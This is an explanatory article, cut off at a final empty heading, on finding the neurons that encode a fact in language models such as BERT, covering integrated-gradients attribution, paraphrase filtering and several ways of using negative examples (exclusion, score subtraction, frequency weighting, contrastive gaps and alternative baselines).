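# Negative examples in the search for the neurons that encode a fact

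## How are the neurons behind a fact found?

Language models complete a sentence such as "The capital of France is ___" with the right word. They compute the answer from millions or billions of numerical parameters, which are adjusted by training on large amounts of text, not by entering facts one at a time. Since about 2020, researchers have tried to work out which of a model's internal units, called neurons, produce a particular answer. They are partly curious about how the models work, and partly hope to correct or delete one fact without retraining the whole model or disturbing other facts.

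Researchers usually score every neuron on several paraphrases of the same fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and keep the neurons that score highly on most of them. A proposed addition is to use negative examples, which are sentences that express a different fact, usually in the same wording, such as "The capital of Germany is ___". A neuron that matters as much for Berlin as for Paris probably has little to do with France in particular, so the researcher can drop it or give it less weight.

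*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) introduced the original procedure, which negative examples are meant to repair. Dai and colleagues published a revised version in May 2022 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. The method is old for the field and was tested on a small model, but later work on negative examples starts from it.

### What a neuron is

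A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, turns each word or word-piece of its input into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from one position in the sentence to another. The feed-forward layer, also called the MLP, then works on each position separately. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, noted that the feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters and proposed a way of reading them. Leaving out constant terms, such a layer computes

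$$FF(x) = f(x \cdot K^\top) \cdot V$$

Here x is the vector at one position, K and V are parameter matrices, and f is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of K is a key, and the matching row of V is its value. The layer takes the inner product of x with each key, which is large when x points in a similar direction to the key, and applies f to get an activation. It then multiplies each value by its activation and adds up the results to produce its output. A neuron consists of a key, its activation and its value.

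To find out what the keys match, Geva and colleagues picked 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model at random and gave graduate students the 25 fragments of training text that activated each key most strongly. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9. For example, one key in the first layer was activated most strongly by fragments ending in the word "substitutes". Patterns of meaning became more common in layers 10 to 16, such as a key that was activated most strongly by passages about television shows, however they were worded.

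The values are harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a ranking of possible next words and compared its top word with the word that followed the fragment that most activated the key. In the upper layers, the two matched in up to 3.5% of cases. Random guessing would match in 0.0004%, so the link is not due to chance, but most neurons do not clearly pair a pattern with a word.

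In the same experiments, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least about 68% of cases, the word ranked highest by the layer as a whole was not the top-ranked word of any single neuron. A list of active neurons is therefore nearly useless for finding a fact, which requires an estimate of how much each neuron contributed to a particular answer.

### Scoring neurons on a single prompt

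The fact must first be written as a sentence that a model can complete. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) set the pattern for most later work. They stored facts as triples of subject, relation and object, turned each triple into a sentence with one word missing, and checked how highly the model ranked the right word. Dai and colleagues use the same format, so the triple (Azerbaijan, capital, Baku) becomes "The capital of Azerbaijan is ___". Their model, BERT-base, learns by filling in missing words. It has 12 layers with 3,072 feed-forward neurons each, or 36,864 in all. Dai and colleagues look only at activations at the position of the blank.

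Their score adapts integrated gradients, a technique that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) developed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. The simplest measure of an input's contribution is the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when the input changes slightly. Sundararajan and colleagues show why this can fail, using a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, even though the output would be 0 without it. Integrated gradients instead starts from a baseline that represents absence, moves in a straight line to the actual input, and adds up the gradients along the way. In the example the sum is 1, so x correctly gets credit for the whole output.

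Dai and colleagues apply this to one neuron at a time. Let w̄ be the neuron's activation when the model reads prompt x normally, and let P(w) be the probability that the model gives to the correct answer when someone fixes the neuron at w instead. The attribution score is

$$\mathrm{Attr} = \bar{w} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

As α goes from 0 to 1, the neuron goes from silent to its normal activation, and the integral collects the changes in the answer's probability. A computer cannot evaluate the integral exactly, so Dai and colleagues replace it with a sum over 20 evenly spaced steps:

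$$\mathrm{Attr} \approx \frac{\bar{w}}{20} \sum_{k=1}^{20} \frac{\partial P\left(\frac{k}{20}\bar{w}\right)}{\partial w}$$

Twenty steps is the low end of the range Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. They found that 20 to 300 steps are enough to approximate the integral to within 5%, and they advise users to check the result against a known total.

Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the attributions for all inputs add up to the output at those inputs minus the output at the baseline. When only one neuron's value changes, there is only one attribution, so it must equal P(w̄) − P(0). A score of 0.05 means that setting this neuron alone to zero would lower the probability of the correct answer by five percentage points, apart from the error of the 20-step sum.

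An integrated gradients score does not show whether a neuron affects the answer directly or through other neurons. In *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Yu and Ananiadou distinguish "value neurons", which directly raise the answer's probability, from "query neurons", which lie in earlier layers and help activate the value neurons. An integrated gradient runs through all the later layers, so it can credit either kind. Yu and Ananiadou also note that the method needs repeated forward and backward passes, which is tolerable for BERT-base but restrictive for a large model with millions of neurons. They therefore propose a score that takes less compute, based on how much adding a neuron's output raises the log probability of the answer.

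### Keeping what the paraphrases have in common

High-scoring neurons on one prompt are a mixed lot. Some may carry the fact. Others may respond to the word order or to a particular phrase, and still help the model towards the right answer. Dai and colleagues call these false positives and try to remove them with paraphrases, in four steps:

1. Collect several prompts that express the same fact in varied wording.
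2. Compute the attribution score of every neuron on each prompt.
3. On each prompt, keep the neurons whose score exceeds 0.2 times the highest score on that prompt. If the strongest neuron scores 0.10, everything above 0.02 stays. This is the coarse set.
4. Across all prompts, keep the neurons that appear in more than p% of the coarse sets.

The neurons left at the end are the refined neurons, which Dai and colleagues call "knowledge neurons".

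They start p at 70% and move it up or down in steps of five points until the facts have between two and five neurons each on average. The rule is convenient, but it makes the small number of neurons per fact partly a choice. If they had aimed for twenty, the same procedure might well have found twenty with a lower p. The 2021 version fixed p at 50% and the score threshold at 0.3 of the maximum, and found an average of 5.99 neurons per fact.

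Dai and colleagues reason that false positives depend on a prompt's wording, so prompts with different wording will not share them, while the neurons for the fact will recur because the fact is the same in every prompt. The filter therefore needs many paraphrases of each fact. Dai and colleagues took theirs from PARAREL, a collection that Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) built for another purpose in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. PARAREL has 328 templates for 38 relations, with 2 to 20 templates per relation and an average of 8.63. For example, "[X] is produced by [Y]", "[X] is a product of [Y]" and "[Y] and its product [X]" all express the relation between a product and its manufacturer. Elazar and colleagues began with one template per relation from Petroni and colleagues and added paraphrases from an earlier automatic collection after removing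 the wrong ones. They took more from Wikipedia sentences and wrote the rest themselves. Graduate students who checked the paraphrases agreed with the intended label for 95.5% of them. Dai and colleagues left out relations with fewer than four templates, leaving 34 relations.

The prompts express the same fact to a human reader, but it is less clear that they do for BERT. Elazar and colleagues measured how often a model gives the same answer to two paraphrases about the same subject, even when it can choose only among plausible answers. BERT-base did so for 58.5% of the pairs. For the Nissan Livina Geniss, a car, the larger BERT model answered Nissan after "is produced by" and Renault after "is created by". When Elazar and colleagues grouped that model's internal vectors at the blank by similarity, the groups followed the template more than the subject. A neuron that carries a fact under one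 wording might therefore do little under another, and the filter would discard it. The assumption looks safer for some relations, such as capitals, where the larger model was consistent for 92% of the pairs.

The choice of paraphrases can also go wrong in a simpler way. The code library *knowledge neurons*, a replication of the method by the research group EleutherAI, includes a worked example for Paris with seven prompts and a p of 50%, so a neuron must appear in at least four coarse sets to be kept. Five of the prompts describe Paris as the capital of France, one is about the location of the Eiffel Tower, and one is about the most populous city in France. These prompts are looser than PARAREL's templates. They all have the answer "Paris", but they do not all express the same triple, so a neuron that promotes the word "Paris" in any French context would do very well on them.

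### What the refined neurons did in BERT

Dai and colleagues tested the refined neurons by changing their activations while the model ran. Setting the activations to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31.17%. These are relative changes, so a probability of 0.50 would fall to about 0.35 or rise to about 0.66. The researchers also looked at how the neurons behave on sentences from the web, and tried to rewrite facts by changing the neurons' values.

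The suppression result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the attribution score already measures how much silencing a neuron lowers the answer's probability, and neurons are chosen for having this effect on most of the paraphrases. Suppression does show that the effects persist when the whole set is silenced together, which the individual scores don't guarantee. Amplification is a more independent test, because the score uses only activations between zero and normal and so doesn't measure what happens at twice the normal activation.

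Neither result shows whether the neurons are specific to one fact. As a control, the 2021 version also sampled an unrelated fact for each target fact. The interventions barely affected the unrelated facts: −0.39% under suppression and −0.15% under amplification, against −37.03% and +46.42% for the target facts with that version's settings. EleutherAI's replication got broadly similar results, with a somewhat larger effect on the unrelated facts. The library's documentation gives a possible reason: Dai and colleagues may have always drawn the unrelated fact from a different relation, whereas the replication only made sure that it was a different entry. If so, the original control compared the capital of France with somebody's birthplace or the maker of a car, but not with the capital of Germany, which the interventions would be more likely to affect.

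It is also unclear how much of a fact four neurons can hold. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied whole layers in two much larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They ran prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and, in some layers, replaced the vectors for the name with those from the same sentence about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need those layers to retrieve the fact. For most facts the model needed several layers, often not adjacent ones, and for most at least one other set of layers was also sufficient. They conclude that the storage and retrieval of facts is "far from being well understood". Their experiments do not contradict the numbers from BERT, but they make it hard to treat a handful of neurons as the place where a fact is stored. Silencing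 a few neurons can break one step of a longer process, or it can have little effect because the model retrieves the fact through other layers.

### The neurons that facts share

The figures that matter most for negative examples are counts of the refined neurons that two facts share. Dai and colleagues counted these for their own method and for a baseline that runs the same procedure with a neuron's activation in place of its attribution score.

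| Score | Neurons per fact | In common, same relation | In common, different relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 4.13 | 1.23 | 0.09 |
| Activation only (baseline) | 3.96 | 2.85 | 1.92 |

The attribution method separates facts from different relations very well. A fact about a capital and a fact about a manufacturer share almost no neurons, whereas with the baseline they share nearly half. The gain is much smaller for two facts from the same relation, which still share an average of 1.23 of their roughly four neurons, or 30%. Silencing the neurons for the capital of France would therefore, on average, also silence more than one of the neurons for the capital of Germany.

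The paraphrase filter could hardly have prevented this. Rewriting "The capital of France is ___" as "France's capital is ___" changes the wording but keeps the subject (France), the relation ("capital of") and the answer (Paris). A neuron that responds to any request for a capital (a relation neuron) therefore passes the filter for France as easily as a neuron specific to France and Paris, and it passes for Germany too. A neuron that responds to France whatever the question (an entity neuron) also passes, though it would show up as overlap between facts about France rather than between facts about capitals. More paraphrases do not help, because they all keep the same subject and relation.

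The 1.23 is an average over pairs of facts, and not every shared neuron is necessarily a relation neuron. Some facts of the same relation have the same answer, so two countries may share a neuron simply because the official language of both is English. In the data of Elazar and colleagues, always giving a relation's most common answer is right 23.1% of the time on average. Other shared neurons may respond to the type of answer. In the examples that Dai and colleagues printed in 2021, neuron 1122 of layer 10 belongs to both the capital of Azerbaijan and the birthplace of the composer Kurt Schwertsik. Those are different relations, but both answers are cities.

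Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, reports a much more extreme case from GPT-2 Small, an early model that predicts the next word. He applied the attribution method to the model's last layer and took the 20 highest-scoring neurons on each of 20 prompts about different facts. Eight neurons each appeared in 16 to 19 of the 20 lists. Silencing the top 20 raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points, whereas it should have fallen if those neurons stored the fact. He concludes that they route information that attention has already supplied. This is a single-author preprint about one layer of one small model, and lists from single prompts are closer to Dai and colleagues' coarse sets than to their refined neurons. Balogh leaves open whether the same holds for BERT, where the 0.09 in the table suggests far less sharing across relations. Still, his lists show how easily neurons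 with no tie to a fact can get high attribution scores for it.

Paraphrases change only the wording of a fact, so identifying a relation neuron requires prompts that keep the relation and change the fact. The to-do list for EleutherAI's library includes adding negative examples, "expressing a different fact in the same way", to the search for refined neurons.

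## How do negative examples change the calculation?

The to-do entry lists the idea without a formula. EleutherAI (2021) put the library online in July of that year, and as of December 2024 its last recorded change was in February 2022. Researchers have published several calculations that could supply a formula, though most of those researchers were looking for something other than a single fact, such as the neurons behind social bias.

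A prompt chosen as a negative example could turn out to express the target fact. A similar problem may have affected the library's own replication. Its unrelated facts only had to be different PARAREL entries, and the library's author later realised that two such entries could express the same fact. Some of the "unrelated" prompts may therefore have been about the target, which would help to explain why the side effects looked larger than in the original experiments. The author planned to rerun the experiments. In a negative example, this mistake would do more damage, because the researcher would throw out the neurons they were looking for.

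In what follows, the target fact is that Paris is the capital of France, and the negative example is "The capital of Germany is ___".

### Removing neurons that also appear for the negative

The simplest reading of the proposal is set exclusion. The researcher finds the refined neurons for France as before, computes a coarse set for each negative example, and deletes every neuron that appears in any of them:

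$$R = R_{\text{pos}} \setminus (N_1 \cup N_2 \cup \dots \cup N_k)$$

Here R_pos is the set of neurons that pass the paraphrase filter, and N₁ to N_k are the coarse sets of the k negative examples. A shared neuron is removed even if it matters much more for Paris than for Berlin.

This makes the result sensitive to the threshold. Suppose the highest score on the Germany sentence is only 0.04, perhaps because the model gives Berlin a lower probability. With Dai and colleagues' setting, the threshold is 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.008. If a neuron scores 0.09 for Paris and 0.01 for Berlin, its Berlin score exceeds the threshold, so the researcher deletes it, although its Paris score is nine times as high.

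Exclusion also removes more neurons with each added negative example, because the union of the coarse sets can only grow. In BERT, deleting the refined neurons of one other fact of the same relation would leave an average of about 2.9 of the original 4.13 neurons. Deleting a coarse set would probably leave fewer, because coarse sets come from single prompts and contain more false positives. Deleting the coarse sets for a dozen countries might leave none.

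A researcher can soften the rule by deleting only neurons that turn up in many negatives. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, do this with questions from several fields and a limit of 30% of the questions. They call the deleted neurons "common neurons", and they checked which words these neurons promote in the language model Llama-2-7B. One neuron promoted "in", "and" and "to", another promoted the names of months, and others promoted punctuation or the letters B and C, which label answers in multiple-choice questions. None of these has much to do with a particular fact, so deleting them seems safe. But they are not relation neurons either, and there is little reason to expect a 30% limit on a mixed set of questions to remove relation neurons.

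### Subtracting the scores

Exclusion throws away the information about how much a neuron contributes to each fact. Subtraction keeps it. The researcher averages a neuron's attribution score over the positive prompts and takes away its average over the negative ones:

$$D(n) = \overline{\mathrm{Attr}}_{\text{pos}}(n) - \overline{\mathrm{Attr}}_{\text{neg}}(n)$$

A neuron that scores 0.05 on both sides ends up at zero. One that scores 0.05 for Paris and 0.01 for Berlin keeps 0.04.

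Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Neurons*, use a difference of this kind to look for neurons that favour true answers on any subject. Each prompt contains a question with a right and a wrong answer, labelled A and B in random order. They score every neuron once for the letter of the right answer and once for the letter of the wrong one, then average the difference over many questions. Both scores come from the same prompt, so a neuron that only helps the model answer with a letter should largely cancel out. The subject changes from question to question, so neurons tied to one subject should average out too. Someone looking for a single fact needs a different comparison, because it must keep the neurons tied to that fact's subject.

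Negative scores complicate the subtraction. An attribution score is negative when the neuron lowers the answer's probability. Li and colleagues go through the four combinations of signs and regard a neuron that raises the right answer's probability and lowers the wrong one's as the clearest case of a truth neuron. In a search for facts, such a neuron could rank first mainly because it lowers the probability of the other fact's answer. A neuron that scores 0.02 for Paris and −0.05 for Berlin gets 0.07, so it ranks above one that scores 0.06 for Paris and 0 for Berlin. If both scores are negative, the result can be misleading. Scores of −0.01 for Paris and −0.05 for Berlin give +0.04, although the neuron makes Paris less likely. It would be sensible to require a positive score on the target before subtracting.

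The two scores in the subtraction may also be on different scales. Suppose the model gives Paris a probability of 0.90 on the France sentence and Berlin 0.45 on the Germany sentence, and silencing a relation neuron would reduce each probability by a tenth of its value. The neuron scores 0.09 for France and 0.045 for Germany, so the subtraction leaves half of its France score, only because the model gives Paris a higher probability than Berlin. To deal with differences in scale, Chen and colleagues divide each neuron's score by the total score of all neurons for the same question, which should bring the two scores closer together.

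Two precautions from *Truth Neurons* carry over well. First, Li and colleagues keep only the questions that the model answers correctly, reasoning that there is otherwise no knowledge to find. Negatives need the same check, because if the model does not know Germany's capital, a neuron's score for "Berlin" reveals little about how the model retrieves capitals. Second, they test statistically whether each neuron's average difference is above zero, correcting for the large number of neurons, and they select neurons on one half of the data and test them on the other. This is harder with a single fact, because PARAREL offers only a handful of paraphrases per fact, whereas they started with 790 questions.

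### Weighting by frequency

Chen and colleagues combine their 30% limit with a gentler adjustment, in a method they call QRNCA. They turn each question into a multiple-choice question and let the model answer with a letter, which allows them to study answers that are longer than one word. They use three prompt templates per question, shuffle the options, and add up each neuron's attribution scores over the templates. The neurons above 0.2 times the highest score form the question's "cluster", which is a coarse set under another name. Each neuron then gets a weight:

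$$\text{weight}(n) = \log \frac{|C|}{c(n) + 1}$$

|C| is the number of clusters, one per question, and c(n) is how many of them contain the neuron. The neuron's final score is its normalised attribution score times this weight. Chen and colleagues take the 20 neurons with the highest final scores, delete the common neurons, and are left with 12 to 17 on average, depending on the subject or language. In their tests both the weighting and the deletion made the neurons' effects more specific.

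Every other question in the collection serves as a negative example here, so nobody has to write separate ones. Search engines have long used nearly the same formula to give less weight to words that occur in most documents, since those words are a poor guide to what any one document is about.

With 100 clusters and natural logarithms, the weight can reverse the order of two neurons:

| Neuron | Attribution score | Clusters with the neuron | Weight | Final score |
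|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 30 | ln(100/31) = 1.17 | 0.059 |
| B | 0.02 | 1 | ln(100/2) = 3.91 | 0.078 |

Neuron A contributes two and a half times as much to the answer as neuron B, but B ranks higher because it appears only in the target question's cluster. B would still rank higher as long as A appeared in at least 20 clusters. The base of the logarithm doesn't affect the ranking, since changing it scales all the weights equally.

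A neuron's weight falls rather slowly as it appears in more clusters. A neuron in 30 of the 100 clusters still has about 30% of B's weight, and one in half of the clusters has 17%. Without the 30% limit, a neuron with a very high attribution score could stay near the top even if it appeared in nearly every cluster. Neuron A is kept because it appears in exactly 30% of the clusters, and only neurons that appear in more than 30% are deleted.

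The effect on a relation neuron depends on what else is in the collection. If only three of the 100 questions ask for a capital and a "capital of" neuron appears in those three clusters, its weight is ln(100/4) = 3.22, which is 82% of B's, so it would count as almost unique to France. If all 100 questions ask for capitals and the neuron appears in 90 clusters, its weight drops to 0.09. Chen and colleagues drew their questions from six school subjects and, in a second dataset, from six languages, because they wanted to find neurons for a field or a language as well as for a question. A researcher who wanted to filter out relation neurons would have to fill the collection with questions about the same relation.

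A mixed collection does give low weights to neurons that score high almost everywhere. The eight neurons that recurred in most of Balogh's 20 lists for GPT-2 Small would get weights between zero and 0.16, compared with 2.30 for a neuron in a single list. On average, 7.3 of the 20 neurons in a list were among the 27 that he classes as routing neurons. Silencing the 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer on 17 of the 20 prompts and clearly lowered it on only one, so a filter that removed the recurring neurons would at least remove ones that are suspect for other reasons.

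The formula is useless for very small collections. With one target and one negative example, a neuron found only in the target's cluster gets a weight of log(2/2) = 0, as if it contributed nothing, and a shared neuron gets a weight below zero. Larger collections take longer to process. QRNCA needs about 120 seconds per question on three graphics processors from 2017, so 100 questions take more than three hours, although the same clusters can then be reused for all 100 facts.

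### Scoring the gap between two answers

The researcher can also draw a contrast from the France sentence alone, by asking why the model prefers "Paris" to "Berlin".

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, introduced this kind of question for language models, though they scored input words rather than neurons. Their example is "Can you stop the dog from ___", which GPT-2 completes with "barking". Ordinary methods tend to give most of the credit to "from", the last word before the blank. That word explains why the verb ends in "-ing", but not why the model chose "barking" over "crying". When Yin and Neubig scored the input words by their effect on the difference between the model's outputs for "barking" and "crying", most of the credit went to "dog". When they replaced "crying" with "walking" in the comparison, it went to "stop".

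They tested the idea on pairs of English sentences in which a rule of grammar determines which earlier word matters. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" is the reason for "themselves" instead of "herself". In both GPT-2 and the similar GPT-Neo, contrastive scores generally picked out the right word better than ordinary scores, which did not always beat random numbers.

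Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Devil is in the Neurons*, applied the same idea to neurons in BERT and a related model, RoBERTa. They gave the models sentences such as "The Gender of this lonely person is ___" and looked for neurons that widen the gap between "female" and "male". Their method, integrated gap gradients, replaces the probability of one answer in the attribution score with the size of the gap between two:

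$$\mathrm{IG}^2 = \bar{w} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial\, \left| P_1(\alpha \bar{w}) - P_2(\alpha \bar{w}) \right|}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of the two answers. As with the ordinary score, the integral equals the size of the gap with the neuron at its normal activation minus the size of the gap with the neuron silent.

The absolute value makes sense for social bias, where an imbalance in either direction is a problem, but it would be a mistake for facts. Suppose the model gives Paris 0.3 and Berlin 0.5 when a neuron is inactive, and Paris 0.5 and Berlin 0.3 when it is active. This neuron alone turns a wrong answer into a right one, but the size of the gap is 0.2 both times, so the neuron scores zero. Without the absolute value, the gap goes from −0.2 to +0.2 and the neuron scores 0.4.

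Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, use the version without the absolute value on three newer models. On a separate test of bias, silencing the neurons it found cut the bias score by 85% in Llama 3.1 8B, 22% in Gemma 3 4B and 26% in Olmo 3 7B. Silencing neurons found by a method that uses only how often a neuron is active on biased and neutral text cut the score by 20%, 1% and 5%, respectively. This suggests that differences in a neuron's effect on the answer are more useful for finding bias neurons than differences in when it is active. However, a model that chose at random between the two people in a question would also get a bias score of zero, so a fall in the score could partly reflect damage to the model.

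Scoring the signed gap between two answers on one prompt gives the same number as scoring each answer separately and subtracting, as Li and colleagues do with their two letters, because the integral of a difference equals the difference of the integrals. The methods differ only when the second score comes from a different sentence.

Whether a relation neuron cancels out depends on whether its score is computed from probabilities or logits. A logit is the raw number a model gives each word before converting these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose that a "capital of" neuron doubles the probability of every capital. Paris goes from 0.40 to 0.80 and Berlin from 0.01 to 0.02. The gap in probability grows from 0.39 to 0.78, so the neuron gets a score of 0.39 for preferring Paris, even though it doubles both probabilities. The difference between two logits equals the logarithm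 of the ratio between the two probabilities. That ratio is 40 to 1 both before and after, so a score based on logits is zero. Liu et al. and Gamboa et al. both describe a gap in logits, but their formulas use probabilities. Using the logits themselves would be a better way to filter out relation neurons.

Even then, the gap cannot exclude an entity neuron. A neuron that promotes anything French after the word "France" promotes Paris but not Berlin, so it scores highly regardless of which fact about France the sentence is testing.

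### Starting from the neuron's value on the negative prompt

The ordinary attribution score starts from zero, which amounts to asking what would happen if the neuron were silent. A relation neuron is active for France and gets credit for it, even if it is just as active for Germany. Integrated gradients can start from any baseline, however, and the neuron's activation on the negative prompt is a natural choice:

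$$\mathrm{Attr}_{\text{neg}} = (\bar{w} - w') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial\, m\big(w' + \alpha(\bar{w} - w')\big)}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

Here w̄ is the neuron's activation on the France sentence and w′ is its activation on the Germany sentence. The function m scores the answer, for example as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Berlin". The model reads the France sentence throughout, and the Germany sentence supplies only the starting value. The sum equals m(w̄) − m(w′), which is how much m would fall if the neuron had its Germany activation instead.

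When a neuron is equally active on both prompts, the factor in front of the integral is zero, so the score is zero no matter how much the model depends on the neuron. If the activation is 3.0 for France and 0.5 for Germany, the score measures only the effect of the rise from 0.5 to 3.0. This calculation requires no threshold and avoids differences in scale between two sets of scores.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this baseline with a difference in logits to study how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. Their pairs differ in number, such as "The parents", which calls for "are", and "The parent", which calls for "is". They averaged each neuron's score over 300 pairs, kept the highest-scoring neurons, and held all the others at their average activation. When they scored neurons by multiplying the difference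 in activation by a single gradient from a simplified copy of the model, about 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the original preference on 40 new pairs. Integrated gradients needed more neurons to do as well, and ten times as many backward passes through the model. A single fact offers far fewer pairs than agreement, which is a rule that holds across countless sentences.

The calculation takes the least compute when it uses the gradient from the unmodified model. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this form, known as attribution patching, to find the neurons that support different tasks. A neuron's score is its difference in activation between two inputs times the gradient of the task's measure. The score is therefore nonzero only if the neuron reacts differently to the two inputs and the output is sensitive to the neuron. However, the gradient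 at a single point can be zero even when the neuron matters, a problem that integrated gradients were designed to avoid.

The choice of baseline may not make much difference in practice. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) compared the two baselines and found that they ranked the top 50 neurons identically and shared 944 of the top 1,024. The top 50 therefore included no neurons with equal activation on both inputs, because changing the baseline would have reduced their scores to zero. The result may only show that this syntactic circuit had few such neurons near the top. The baseline may matter more for two facts with the same relation, because a neuron that helps with both capitals is likely to be active on both sentences, although the overlap in BERT doesn't show whether it is equally active.

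With this baseline, a neuron can get a positive score for a fact even if it is inactive on that fact's prompt. Suppose a neuron is inactive for France and active for Germany, and makes "Paris" less likely when it is active. Moving it to its Germany value would make "Paris" less likely, so it gets a positive score, and a researcher might list it among the neurons for the capital of France. With a baseline of zero, the same neuron would have scored zero. Setting it to zero on the France sentence would change nothing, because it is already at zero. Suppression and boosting cannot test neurons of this kind, and a fair test would have to substitute their activations from the negative prompt.

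### Which answer to score on the negative prompt

Exclusion, subtraction and frequency weighting all require an attribution score on the Germany sentence, and an attribution score is always calculated for a particular answer. The researcher can use "Berlin" to measure how much a neuron helps the model give the right answer about Germany, or keep "Paris" to measure how much the neuron pushes the model towards that wrong answer.

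| Type of neuron | Score for "Berlin" | Score for "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes all capitals after "capital of" | high | positive, but small |
| Promotes "Paris" in any sentence about a capital | zero or negative | positive |
| Promotes "Paris" only when the subject is France | about zero | about zero |

Scoring "Berlin" therefore exposes relation neurons, but it misses a neuron that promotes the word "Paris" regardless of the country. Subtracting the score on the negative prompt can even move such a neuron up the ranking, because promoting "Paris" lowers the probability of "Berlin" and so makes that score negative. Scoring "Paris" on the negative prompt instead exposes the neuron, which would be useful with prompts as loose as those in EleutherAI's worked example.

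Subtraction can have little effect when "Paris" is scored on the Germany sentence, because silencing a neuron cannot lower an answer's probability by more than its starting value. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.005 there, no neuron can score more than 0.005, and subtracting that from a score of 0.05 for France hardly changes it. Exclusion has the opposite problem. Its threshold is relative to the highest score on the prompt, so it always produces a list of neurons, even when all the scores are tiny and the differences between them may be little more than noise. Scoring the logarithm of the probability would help with subtraction, because a neuron that doubles the probability of "Paris" from 0.0025 to 0.005 would then score the same as one that doubles it from 0.4 to 0.8.

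Chen and colleagues score the right answer to each question, the equivalent of "Berlin". In their multiple-choice format, the right answer is only a letter, and two unrelated questions can both have the answer B. A neuron that promotes the letter B then looks like a shared neuron for a reason unrelated to either fact. Shuffling the options across the templates reduces the problem, but the letter neurons among their common neurons suggest that shuffling did not remove it.

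## Which sentence should serve as the negative example?

"The capital of Germany is ___" keeps the relation and changes the subject. A researcher could also keep France and change the relation, as in "The official language of France is ___", or use another sentence that ends in "Paris". All of these express a different fact from the target, but using each as the negative example removes a different kind of neuron.

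### Changing the subject, the relation or both

Take an invented example with two countries and two relations, which makes four prompts. The researcher scores each prompt for its own right answer: Paris, Berlin, French and German. Five neurons have these attribution scores:

| Neuron | France, capital | Germany, capital | France, language | Germany, language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
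| Entity | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Template | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Fact | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The relation neuron helps with any prompt about a capital, and the entity neuron helps with any prompt about France. The template neuron responds to the frame "The ... of ... is ___", which all four prompts share. The fact neuron matters only when the prompt is about the capital of France. The answer neuron promotes "Paris" on every prompt, which helps on only one because the other three have different answers.

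The next table shows each neuron's score for the capital of France minus its score on a negative example. The last column combines all four prompts.

| Neuron | Minus Germany, capital | Minus France, language | Minus Germany, language | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Entity | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Template | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fact | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
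| Answer | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

A negative example that changes only the subject removes the relation neuron but leaves the entity neuron. Changing only the relation does the opposite. Changing both is the weakest of the three options because it removes only the template neuron.

The interaction is a difference between two differences:

$$I = (s_{\text{F,cap}} - s_{\text{G,cap}}) - (s_{\text{F,lang}} - s_{\text{G,lang}})$$

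Here s is a neuron's score on a prompt, F and G are France and Germany, and cap and lang are the relations. The first bracket measures how much higher the neuron scores for France than for Germany on the capital question, and the second measures the same difference on the language question. The entity neuron scores 0.20 higher for France in both cases, so its final score is zero. Only a neuron that depends on the combination of France and "capital of" has a nonzero final score.

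The Germany–language prompt matters for neurons that have more than one function, even though the other two negatives already expose the relation, entity and template neurons between them. Suppose a neuron contributes 0.40 on every prompt and another 0.25 for the capital of France, so its scores are 0.65, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.40. Subtracting the other two negatives in full gives −0.15, because the template part is subtracted twice. Adding back the fourth score, from the Germany–language prompt, gives 0.25. This is the part specific to the fact, and it would be lost under exclusion, which would discard the neuron.

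The fourth prompt also adds a source of error. A neuron that encodes only the fact that Germans speak German might score 0, 0, 0 and 0.30. Its interaction is +0.30, so it would rank above the fact neuron for Paris even though it scores 0 on the France–capital prompt. Requiring a positive score on the target prompt excludes it, as with simple subtraction. Differences in the model's confidence also matter more with four prompts than with two, which is another reason to compute the scores from logits.

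### Another fact with the same answer

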